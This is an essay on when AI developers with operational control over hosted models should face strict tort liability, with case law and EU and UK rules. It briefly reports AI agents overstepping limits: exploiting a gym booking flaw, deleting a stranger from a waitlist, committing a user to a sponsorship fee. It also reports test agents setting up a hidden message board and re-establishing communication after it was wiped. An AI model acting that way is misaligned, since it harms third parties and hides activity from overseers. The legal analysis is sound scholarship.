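# When Strict Liability Should Attach to AI Developers Who Control How Their Systems Operate

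## Fault, strict liability and what a developer controls after release

Tort law decides when someone who has caused harm must compensate the person who suffered it. Under its general rule, negligence, whoever caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful. Legal scholars disagree about which rule suits the companies that build AI models. A company that trains a model and decides how to release it (a developer) often keeps running the model on its own computers, where it can alter the model or switch it off. A lawnmower maker has no such power over a mower it has sold. Part of the disagreement is about whether this continuing power justifies strict liability, and how much of it a developer must hold before the rule applies.

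A minor incident in Australia shows how many parties can be involved in one harm. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, August 2026) describes a man who asked his AI agent, a program that lets a model take actions online, to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly found a security flaw in the booking system, reserved classes months beyond the normal limit, and removed a stranger from a waitlist to move the man up. *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* (The Next Web) reports that the man ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Claude, a model made by Anthropic. It also reports that the gym's software checked a caller's identity before accepting a booking or a waitlist place, but not before accepting a cancellation, so the agent could delete the stranger but could not put them back. Accounts differ on whether the man had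 asked to move up before the first cancellation. *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* (Information Age) reports considerable public scepticism because the man works for a company that sells AI products.

If his account is true, who should compensate the stranger? The user set the goal. He was also the deployer, meaning whoever puts a developer's model to use in a product, service or task, and he connected the model to the tools it used. In commerce, the deployer would usually be a company between the user and the developer. Anthropic trained the model. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer whom The Next Web cites, adds whoever designed the agent software, and even the operator of the vulnerable booking system, to the candidates. In comments that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected for its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), Anthropic warned that making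 developers solely responsible for all harms could hinder progress, and the software company Salesforce pointed to its customers, who decide how to use its tools.

### Four routes to liability

American law offers an injured person four main routes to a developer's money. Negligence is the broadest. Its best-known formula comes from a shipping case, in which the attendant of the barge *Anna C* had been ashore for twenty-one hours when she broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

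B < P × L.

Suppose a developer could eliminate a 2% annual chance of a $5 million loss by making its agent ask for confirmation before cancelling anything. If this safeguard costs $40,000 a year, leaving it out is negligent, because the expected loss is $100,000 a year. If it costs $150,000 a year, the developer can leave it out without being at fault, and the victim bears any loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the loss in either case.

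Courts seldom have such numbers, so they look for other signs of carelessness. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) note that a failure to follow industry safety standards counts heavily. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main rule and describes it as the only one of the four routes that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will go beyond negligence on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful. If they don't, plaintiffs would have to find a careless step in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

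Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specification, such as a cracked neck on one bottle in a million. A design defect affects every unit, because the specification itself is unreasonably dangerous. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk they could have avoided if warned. Van der Merwe and colleagues call the field a mixture, with some standards close to negligence and much variation between states, although it is often described as strict throughout. Manufacturing defects get the strictest treatment but fit AI worst, because an agent that cancels a stranger's booking is usually running the same weights as every other copy. Ramakrishnan adds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

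Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the usual statement of the rule, which is section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. One of the law school's teaching examples is a farmer who burns off straw with every sensible barrier in place, yet about one in ten such fires still escapes.

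The Second Restatement had courts weigh a looser list of factors, including the degree of risk, the likely size of the harm and whether the activity suited its location (quoted in Sykes (2007), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*). Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains that the Third Restatement also dropped the activity's value to the community, which had counted against strict liability. Shavell (2018) surveyed other countries' tort law and found none that limits strict liability to uncommon activities, as American law does.

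Neither element of section 20 mentions control, but control still matters indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts typically decline to impose this kind of liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands. That reason for declining is much weaker for a model that never leaves the developer's computers.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee. In the barge case, a "harbormaster" employed by the Grace Line, the company that had chartered the tug, carelessly helped check the mooring lines. The court held the company liable because it found that checking lines was part of his job. Nobody had to show that the Grace Line itself was careless, so the rule is strict for the employer. But it still requires a wrong by the employee, which weakens the analogy with AI. Software is not a legal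 person and cannot commit a tort, so a court would have to treat the AI agent as if it were an employee and then decide what a reasonably careful agent would have done.

The gym stranger would have a weak claim under most of these routes in an American court. Section 20 covers only physical injury and property damage, not a lost place in a queue. It also assumes reasonable care by all parties, including the gym's software supplier, whose missing check made the cancellation possible. Negligence is little better because, as Ramakrishnan points out, it protects people against purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. These limits would apply however much control Anthropic had.

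### What strict liability leaves to prove

Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault but must still show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's activity. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (reprinted in Open Casebook), Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for blasting, then sent the case back because the parties still disputed whether the blasts had damaged the Dyers' property.

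Strict liability also requires that the harm come from the risk that made the activity dangerous. Simons quotes an illustration from the Second Restatement about a tame bear. If the bear mauls a passer-by, its keeper is liable whatever precautions the keeper took. If the bear escapes, falls asleep on a dark road and is hit by a careful driver, the keeper is liable only for negligence in letting it escape. Similarly, a strict rule adopted because AI agents may break into other people's systems would not cover a user who follows an agent's bad tax advice. Under section 25 of the Third Restatement, a victim's own carelessness reduces the award.

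With AI, the factual link may be the hardest part. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. The gym case was unusually easy to trace because the agent reported in a chat message that it had made the cancellation. Even so, nobody appears to have told the stranger, whom the agent identified only by an account number.

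### What a developer can still do after release

A model is a very large array of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine what the model produces. A developer can change how a model tends to behave by training it further on selected examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hosted model runs on computers the developer operates or directs, and others reach it over the internet. The developer can therefore replace a hosted model's weights for every user at once.

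The developer also has powers that need no retraining. It writes and can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each user's request. It can also put filters around the model. Ramakrishnan recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. A developer can update the software that gives a model its tools, require proof of identity before granting access, and take access away. In April 2026 Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw, though The Next Web gives the reason as running costs and does not mention safety. A developer can also search its logs, by machine or by hand, for suspicious patterns of use, and it can stop serving the model altogether.

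How many of these powers survive depends on the form of release.

| Power | Internal deployment | Hosted model | Customised hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | Full | Full | Full, but the deployer's fine-tuning also shapes behaviour | Can publish a new version; cannot replace copies already downloaded |
| Set instructions and filters | Full | Full, though deployers may add instructions | Shared with the deployer | None over others' copies |
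| Grant or revoke access | Over its own staff and systems | Over every account | Over the deployer and its customised copy | None after download |
| Read logs | Full | All traffic to the model, subject to privacy terms | Traffic to the model, but often little about its purpose | None |
| Update or shut down | Full | Full | Full | None over others' copies |

Internal deployment is a developer's own use or testing of a model, before or without public release. The developer is also the deployer and the user, so nobody else's choices reduce its control. Ramakrishnan notes that product liability fits this setting poorly because the developer has sold nothing.

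A deployer can customise a hosted model by fine-tuning a copy through the developer's interface. The copy stays on the developer's systems, so the developer can still shut it off. The developer's knowledge of the copy declines sooner than its power over it, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards and the developer will learn of this only if it monitors for it. Some developers also give weights to selected partners under agreed conditions, and must then rely partly on a contract for control they previously had by technical means.

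An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A person with modest technical skill can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor undo it. Ramakrishnan describes such a release as effectively irreversible. The powers in the table pass to whoever runs each copy, which may be a cloud company, a business or an individual with a good graphics card.

The gym agent belonged to more than one of these categories. Anthropic controlled the model and could have trained it to refuse, filtered its output or closed the account. It did not control the booking system or OpenClaw, which gave the model its tools, and it could not restore the stranger's place. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse such behaviour, and that nobody had specified which version of Claude the man was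 using.

### Two senses of "control"

All the powers in the table are forms of operational control, meaning control over whether and how a system runs. In ordinary speech, "control" also means being able to predict or steer what a thing does, which we can call behavioural control. A developer can have a lot of operational control but little behavioural control. Axios reports an example from OpenAI, where agents under test had set up a hidden message board inside the company's own systems. Staff dealing with a server outage wiped the board without knowing it existed, and within two days the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI owned the machines and could have stopped the test at any time, but it had not foreseen what the agents would do.

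The gap has technical causes. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, whereas training produces weights that even their makers can barely interpret. Developers test for bad behaviour and fine-tune models to make it rarer, but Ramakrishnan stresses that they often struggle to discover all of a model's abilities before release, and that safety training can wear off over a long conversation. Behavioural control is therefore a matter of degree. A developer can also have it without operational control. For example, the developer of a small, thoroughly tested open-weight model may predict its behaviour well but be unable to switch off any released copy.

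Significant control, the proposed trigger for strict liability, is mainly operational. It means enough practical power over how a system runs after release to change, limit or stop the behaviour that caused the harm, though how much is enough remains in dispute. A developer with weak behavioural control might plead that it could not have known what its agent would do. That plea has some force in negligence, which depends on foreseeable risk, but it does not help the bear's keeper, because the strict rule exists for animals that stay dangerous despite every precaution. California's Assembly Bill 316, which Ramakrishnan cites, already limits the plea by barring defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. The bill does not make anyone strictly liable, so an injured Californian must still establish liability by one of the four routes.

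## The case for tying strict liability to control

None of these four routes makes a developer pay simply because it controls a running model. The argument that control should be enough has four premises, which in their strongest form are:

1. A developer that controls a running model can prevent harm more cheaply than the deployer, the user or the victim.
2. It knows more about the risk than they do, because it trained and tested the model and can see how the model behaves across all its customers.
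3. It runs the model for profit, so the harm is a cost of its business that a stranger should not have to bear.
4. It holds the logs, test results and training records that would show whether it was careless, and victims usually cannot get them.

If all this is true, the developer should pay for harm it had the power to prevent, and the victim should not have to prove negligence.

The claim that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost has the best support. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several economic analyses which found that this tends to be true. Operators can also help prevent harm, but less so as models become more autonomous and developers come to know more than operators do. An earlier paper on software, *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (Beard, Ford and colleagues, 2010), was more cautious. It favored liability for everyone who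 economically controls the risk, and opposed strict liability for software that customers select, operate and maintain themselves. That objection applies less to hosted models, because the customer still selects the model and the task, but the developer runs the computers and installs the updates.

The claim about knowledge holds only as a comparison, because a developer may know far more about its system than its customers do and still not know very much. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how people at AI companies choose the data, design the system, and train, test and tune it. But even the designers often cannot understand a particular decision the system makes.

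Profit is a weaker ground for strict liability than control. The clinic that buys an AI receptionist profits too, and so may the patient who uses it. Profit is a reason to make someone other than the injured stranger pay, but it doesn't single out the developer. Trout also cites an argument that developers can better absorb or spread the cost, but that depends on a company's size. A rich developer of an open-weight model could spread the cost just as well, even though it has no control over the copies.

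Victims do have trouble getting evidence, and Tschider adds that contracts often compound the problem by limiting what an injured customer can claim. A company can also blame the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in or supervises the AI's decision, for missing an error they had little chance of spotting. However, Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that the machines' logs record accidents in such detail that a court can often infer who was at fault without finding the faulty line of code. If the problem is that developers withhold the logs, a court could order them to hand the logs over and still require proof of fault.

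Another problem is that the four premises, taken together, fit many ordinary businesses. A supermarket can keep its floors dry more cheaply than its customers can. It also knows more about spills, profits from the shop and owns the security cameras. Yet a customer who slips must usually prove negligence. Simons finds this gap throughout the field, where the reasons people give for strict liability would, if followed consistently, extend it well beyond the cases where American law imposes it. So the argument needs either a more exact test or some feature of AI that supermarkets lack.

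### Who is best placed to weigh the costs?

Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed a more exact test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*. A court would decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of the accident and to act on the result, rather than make that comparison itself under Judge Hand's formula. That party would bear the loss whether or not it took the precaution.

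In the earlier example, a confirmation step would eliminate $100,000 of expected loss a year. A court applying Hand's formula has to find out whether the step costs $40,000 or $150,000. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court does not need to know the cost or the expected loss. If the developer was best placed to decide whether to add the step, it pays in both cases, so it has reason to estimate the figures correctly and look for a cheaper safeguard. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought courts would usually find it easier to identify who was better informed and better able to act than to do the calculation themselves.

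The ability to analyse a risk and the ability to act on that analysis both matter. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that very rarely causes a user's leg to come off. If it is a cosmetic with many substitutes, and users can take a simple test to find out whether they are at risk, a warned user is probably best placed to choose. If it is the only drug that can save the user's life, the warning is of little use because the user cannot act on it, whereas the manufacturer can research a safer drug. When one party is better at analysing the risk and another is better at acting on it, the court has to compare their relative advantages.

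The manufacturer is not always liable under this test. Someone who drives a lawnmower down the road knows more about that trip than the manufacturer, and would lose a claim against it even with an excellent reason for the trip. But a bystander hit by a stone from the mower could win, even if the manual said not to mow near stones, because the manufacturer can expect people to ignore the manual.

With a hosted model, who is best placed to prevent harm depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a dental clinic gives a hosted agent access to its appointment book and asks it to find a patient an earlier slot, and the agent breaks into another clinic's system to get one. The developer is best placed to prevent this because it can look for similar attempts across thousands of customers, train the model against them, and block the tools that make them possible. The dental clinic sees only its own agent,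 and the other clinic doesn't know about the break-in until after the harm has occurred.

Now suppose the clinic gave the agent a permission it didn't need for the job, to delete patient records, and the agent deleted some. The clinic knew how valuable the records were and could have withheld the permission without giving anything up. The permission would probably have looked ordinary to the developer. The clinic is therefore the better candidate for strict liability in this case, although the developer could still have shut the agent off.

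Deliberate misuse is a harder case. A receptionist who tricks the agent into stealing a rival's patient list understands that act best. But Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that an employer may be better placed than a careless worker to choose equipment that is difficult to misuse. Similarly, if thousands of people try the same trick and one filter would stop them all, the developer may be best placed to prevent the harm, even though each user acted wrongly.

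Hosting a model makes the developer a strong candidate for strict liability, but a court would still have to sort harms by type, and it might have to choose one party when two could have helped prevent the harm. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, reexamined the idea of the cheapest cost avoider and found that splitting the loss may sometimes give better incentives. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes joint liability for AI that developers keep deploying and that keeps changing in response to user data, because both developer and deployer then affect the risk. Under this proposal, the developer could not shift its duty to correct unlawful outcomes onto deployers or users by contract. A deployer that adapts an open model for its own purposes would be the first to be held liable.

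The victim need not wait for the companies to settle which of them should bear the loss. The stranger in the gym case could not have prevented the harm, so Calabresi and Hirschoff's test would put the loss on someone else, regardless of which company was best placed to prevent it. A legislature could let the stranger collect from the developer and let the developer then recover a share from the deployer.

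### Control in older cases

English judges linked strict liability to control long before economists wrote about it. In the early 1860s, water from John Rylands's mill reservoir broke through old mine workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine in Lancashire. Rylands had hired competent contractors and was not personally careless, but in *Rylands v Fletcher* Justice Blackburn held him responsible. Blackburn said that anyone who "for his own purposes" brings onto their land and keeps there something likely to do mischief if it escapes must "keep it in at his peril". He allowed excuses such as the victim's own default or perhaps an act of God, but did not excuse a defendant for having taken reasonable care.

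The reasoning in Rylands v Fletcher is close to the modern argument. Rylands controlled the water and kept it for his own benefit, and Fletcher had no means of protecting himself. An AI agent getting from a developer's computers into someone else's is also rather like the water's escape.

But the House of Lords narrowed the rule when it upheld the decision in 1868. Lord Cairns limited it to "non-natural" uses of land, and the encyclopedia entry *Rylands v. Fletcher* warns that people often mistake Blackburn's broader statement for the rule of the case. In 2003 the House of Lords considered a leak from a council's water pipe that had washed away the ground under a gas main. The council owned the pipe, which served its own block of flats, but it was not liable without fault because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land and not especially dangerous. In English law, then, keeping the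 dangerous thing is necessary for this kind of liability but not sufficient.

Two American decisions concern companies that had passed a dangerous substance to others. In *City of Bloomington, Indiana v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation* (1989), Westinghouse had bought toxic chemicals called PCBs from Monsanto for use in electrical equipment, and some of them ended up in the city's sewers. The city sued both companies, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claims against Monsanto. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, those claims arose from what Westinghouse had done with the chemicals. On the nuisance claim, the court noted that nothing in the city's pleadings suggested Monsanto had kept a right to control the PCBs after selling them.

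Control explains this result well, and a developer that publishes a model's weights resembles Monsanto. But the court in Bloomington only declined to hold a company liable when it had no control, and did not decide that a company with control would have been strictly liable.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) fits the argument less well. American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, leased a tank car and sent 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, through the Chicago area. According to Quimbee's case summary, another railway brought the car to Indiana Harbor's yard, where workers noticed it leaking. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million, according to the trial court's opinion, which vLex reproduces. The trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable. It cited the number of homes nearby and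 the seriousness of the possible harm, even if a spill was unlikely, according to ELR's summary of the ruling.

The Seventh Circuit reversed, mainly because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, wrote that acrylonitrile does not eat through a tank car and that somebody had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car properly. Liability for negligence therefore gave companies enough reason to be careful. Posner also wrote that the relevant activity was transporting the chemical, not making or shipping it. That seems to be a point about control, since Cyanamid did not drive the train or run the yard. But Cyanamid had leased and loaded the car, so it did have some control, and on Posner's reasoning that would have helped a negligence claim. The Seventh Circuit reasoned the same way in *GJ Leasing Co. v. Union Elec. Co.*,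 where it refused to hold the former owner of a building with asbestos insulation strictly liable, because asbestos is safe as long as it does not leak and feasible precautions can prevent leaks.

The older law therefore partly supports the control argument. A company that has given up control of a dangerous thing is likely to escape strict liability, but keeping control is not enough by itself to make a company strictly liable.

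### When the car drives itself

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because control moves from a person to a company's software while the car is on the road. In a 2019 article, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility." Under their proposal, once highly automated cars made up a substantial share of traffic, people injured in accidents arising from the operation of those cars would claim from a fund that the manufacturers paid for. They would not have to prove a defect or negligence, and in return they would give up the right to sue the manufacturer in tort. The proposal rested partly on the expectation that human driving would no longer be much of an issue in a crash.

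This is probably the clearest proposal to tie liability to control, but it has features that a test based on control alone lacks. The fund would cover a recognisable kind of event, bodily injury from the operation of a car, and would spread the cost across an industry. An AI agent can cause anything from a lost gym booking to a power cut, so it would be much harder to decide what a fund for AI agents should cover and what each developer should pay in.

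Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving car to have a company behind it, the "authorised self-driving entity", which answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself, but can lose that immunity by failing to take over after a proper request from the car. Legal responsibility for the driving therefore moves with control. A 2018 Act governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof of fault, and can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. Liability to the victim is therefore strict, but the insurer may still have to prove a defect or fault to recover from the manufacturer.

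In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver and Tesla shared control of the car. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

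Tesla's remaining control was central to the plaintiffs' case. They argued that Tesla could have prevented Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for, and could have done more to keep drivers attentive. The case also supports the premise about evidence, because Tesla had said it did not have important data from the crash, and the plaintiffs' expert then recovered that data from the car's computer. But the jury held Tesla liable for a defective design and a failure to warn, not for having control. Existing product liability law apparently allowed a jury to examine how a company had used its control and to divide the blame between the company and a careless driver.

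### Google's summaries as Google's own statements

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Unlike an ordinary search result, which points to another person's page, a summary is new text that Google's system composed.

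Schneier reports that the decision rests on authorship. The statements count as Google's own, so Google cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the websites it drew on. Supporters of a control test might cite this as a victory, since Google trains the model, runs it and decides where its output appears, but treating a summary as Google's own statement does not make Google strictly liable for damages. In German law, a person can generally get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault, while section 823 of the Civil Code requires intent or negligence before the speaker owes damages.

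The other case Schneier discusses has a similar limit. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a traveller whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, after the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. Air Canada was also the deployer. In Schneier's view, an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it. That would make Google answerable for its summaries, because Google deploys them itself, but when a customer deploys a hosted model, the customer would often be answerable instead of the developer.

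### If the developer is in control, why not ask how it used that control?

The German and Canadian cases, like the Tesla verdict, lead to the main objection. If a developer can change, limit or stop a system, a court can examine whether it did so with reasonable care. The more control the developer has, the more the court can examine, including whether the developer filtered dangerous requests, whether anybody read the logs, and how long a misbehaving agent stayed online after the first complaint. The premises that developers can prevent harm easily and know more about their systems than others do would then support a demanding standard of care, with no need to abandon fault. Posner gave essentially this answer to the railway's argument for strict liability.

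Those who raise the objection can also answer the problem of evidence. Rachum Twaig (2020) suggests specific duties for those who design and operate AI-based robots, such as monitoring them, building in emergency brakes, and supplying support and patches. A company that failed in one of these duties would be presumed negligent, while one that met them would face only ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan would let a victim reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. Either change would remove much of a victim's disadvantage and still leave a careful developer with a defence.

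Defenders of strict liability can answer by pointing to the gap between operational and behavioural control. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that neither developers nor deployers can entirely foresee what their systems will do, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that this could make negligence difficult to prove. It adds that under English law, professionals are normally not negligent if they follow a practice that responsible colleagues accept and that stands up to logical scrutiny. If no developer knows how to make agents reliable, a developer that follows common practice may have a good defence, even though it could have switched its agent off at any moment.

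The foreseeability part of this answer is weaker than it looks, because courts generally require only that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The first developer whose agent cancelled a stranger's booking might say that nobody expected it, but a developer whose agent did the same thing a year later could hardly say so, even if the agent exploited a new flaw. Each publicised incident makes it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so negligence covers more cases.

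Developers will still know of some risks that they cannot yet fix. Suppose a developer has installed every safeguard that a court would expect, and its agents still cause $2 million of harm a year. Unsupervised work on outside websites accounts for $1.2 million of this harm and earns the developer $500,000 in profit. Courts usually examine how carefully a defendant carried on an activity, and seldom whether it should have done less of it. A court could in principle find it negligent to offer the service at all, but the developer will probably pay nothing and keep the service running. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $700,000 a year on the service, so it would have reason to restrict it until the agents improve.

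Control matters here in a way it does not for the supermarket's floors. The developer cannot predict which job will go wrong, but it can decide how many agents run, what they may touch and whether somebody has to approve each step. The developer of an open-weight model cannot make these choices after release, so making it pay for harm would compensate victims but would not change what the existing copies do. The restriction might also be a mistake. If customers gain much more from the service than they pay for it, closing it could cost society more than the $1.2 million of harm, which is one reason Ramakrishnan prefers negligence.

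The reply therefore succeeds for a hosted system that remains substantially risky after reasonable care, where the developer can reduce the risk by running the system less or giving it less access, but control alone is not enough. A developer that hosts a spelling checker has complete control over it and may be unable to explain some of its corrections, but it would be hard to justify making that developer pay for a mistake that reasonable care would not have prevented.

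## How to decide whether a developer's control is significant

Even for a risky hosted system, a court would need to know what kind of control counts and how much is enough. Lawyers and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have proposed four tests that could help. The tests differ on whether a developer must have used its control or only had it, and one might cover a developer that lost all control over its model years ago.

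### The operator and the backend operator

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed strict liability for the "operator", the person who controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from running it. The group preferred this word to "owner" or "user" because a self-driving car can have two operators. The owner, who decides when and where the car drives, is the frontend operator. The company that keeps updating the car's maps and software is the backend operator. Only the operator with more control over the risk would be strictly liable. The group chose between operators based on control because benefit is hard to measure.

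The group called control "a variable concept", ranging from switching a machine on to determining what it does. It expected control to shift towards the backend as systems became more autonomous, because continuous updates would then affect the risk more than starting the system would. A hosted agent fits this description, since a clinic may type one sentence and leave the agent to work out every step.

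But the group wanted strict liability only for technology that can typically cause significant harm. In 2019 it mainly had in mind things of a certain weight and speed that move through public places, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. An agent that causes harm only through a web browser would probably not have qualified.

In October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law based on the same idea. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) includes a full draft. The draft defines a backend operator as someone who keeps defining "the features of the technology" and also supplies data and essential support. It defines control as "any action of an operator that influences the operation of an AI-system". This definition is very broad, because a user who types a prompt also influences the system.

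The draft therefore used a system's danger to narrow the rule. Operators would be strictly liable only for high-risk systems on an official list, which the Commission would review at least every six months. A system was high-risk if, when running autonomously, it had significant potential to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". The operator of a listed system could not avoid liability by arguing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Its main defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. For unlisted systems, courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless it proved that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates.

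The draft also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Everyone harmed by the same operation of a system would share one cap. If a single run of a listed system caused €100,000 of property damage to each of 40 businesses, each would receive €25,000.

One exception would have helped many AI developers. If a clinic was the frontend operator, and the developer was both the backend operator and the producer, the developer would be liable only under product liability law, which requires the victim to show a defect. The developer would face strict operator liability only if it was also the frontend operator or the sole operator. In 2020 it was unclear whether software counted as a product, so the scope of the exception was unclear too. Now that EU law treats software as a product, the exception would cover most hosted models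 that businesses use. The clinic could then be strictly liable for an agent's behaviour while the company that trained and ran the agent was not. This is an odd result for a proposal that bases liability on control.

The Commission never proposed this law. In 2022 it instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove without creating strict liability. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that proposal.

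### "Manufacturer's control" in EU product liability law

The concept of control entered EU law through the reform of product liability. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software among products. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. They may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it allows this, so national laws should be similar. The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. If a hosted model was on sale before then and changes every few weeks, courts may have to decide when an update turns it into a new product.

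Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies part of a product, or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it "has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades". That ability is enough, whereas the Parliament's draft required an action.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a hosted chatbot gives sensible medical advice in January but an update in March makes it recommend dangerous doses, the developer is liable even though the defect arose after the sale. Courts will also judge the product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, and a hosted model may not leave the developer's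 control until the developer retires it.

Control also affects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The relevant period now includes the time when the product was within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that learns of a flaw after launch probably cannot argue that the flaw was undiscoverable at launch. The Expert Group wanted to go further and remove this defence wherever it was predictable that a system might develop in unforeseen ways.

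However, control only extends the period in which a developer answers for defects. The injured person must still prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and that this defect caused the damage. The European Union has made defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, for example by persuading a court that a rare mistake is consistent with the safety people can expect of a chatbot.

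The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work at all. A clinic whose agent deletes its appointment book cannot claim under these rules, and neither can the stranger who lost a place in the gym class.

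### The right to direct how work is done

American courts have long used a control test to decide whether an employer is vicariously liable for harm a worker causes. Employers are usually liable for employees but not for independent contractors. The main difference is whether the company had the right to control how the worker did the job, as well as what the job was, even if it never used that right.

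Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adapts this test to AI agents. When a user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, the user controls the "what" and the agent the "how", much as with a contractor. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the man shared in a plan that included the sponsorship, or the agent chose it without putting it to him. The log of their exchanges would be the main evidence.

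Someone who hires a contractor is usually not liable for how the contractor works, which suggests that a person who uses an AI agent should not bear the loss it causes. But nobody can sue software, so someone else has to take the contractor's place. The developer is the natural candidate if it trained and hosts the agent, because its training and instructions largely determine how the agent works. Treating the developer as the contractor is an inference from the doctrine, and courts have not yet settled the question.

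For Yao, if a person directs every step, the AI is only a tool and ordinary product liability applies. If the agent abandons the user's plan, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a departure from the job so great that the employer is no longer liable. Yao looks to strict product liability in that case too. One incident can pass through several of these stages, so a court would have to find the point in the log where things went wrong.

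The test works better for separating the user from the agent than for choosing between the companies behind the agent. In the gym case, Anthropic's training and OpenClaw's tools both affected how the agent worked. A developer may also have a legal right without any practical power. For example, an open-weight developer that publishes its model under a licence forbidding fraud has a right against fraudsters but cannot stop the copies they run.

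### Florida's "practical control"

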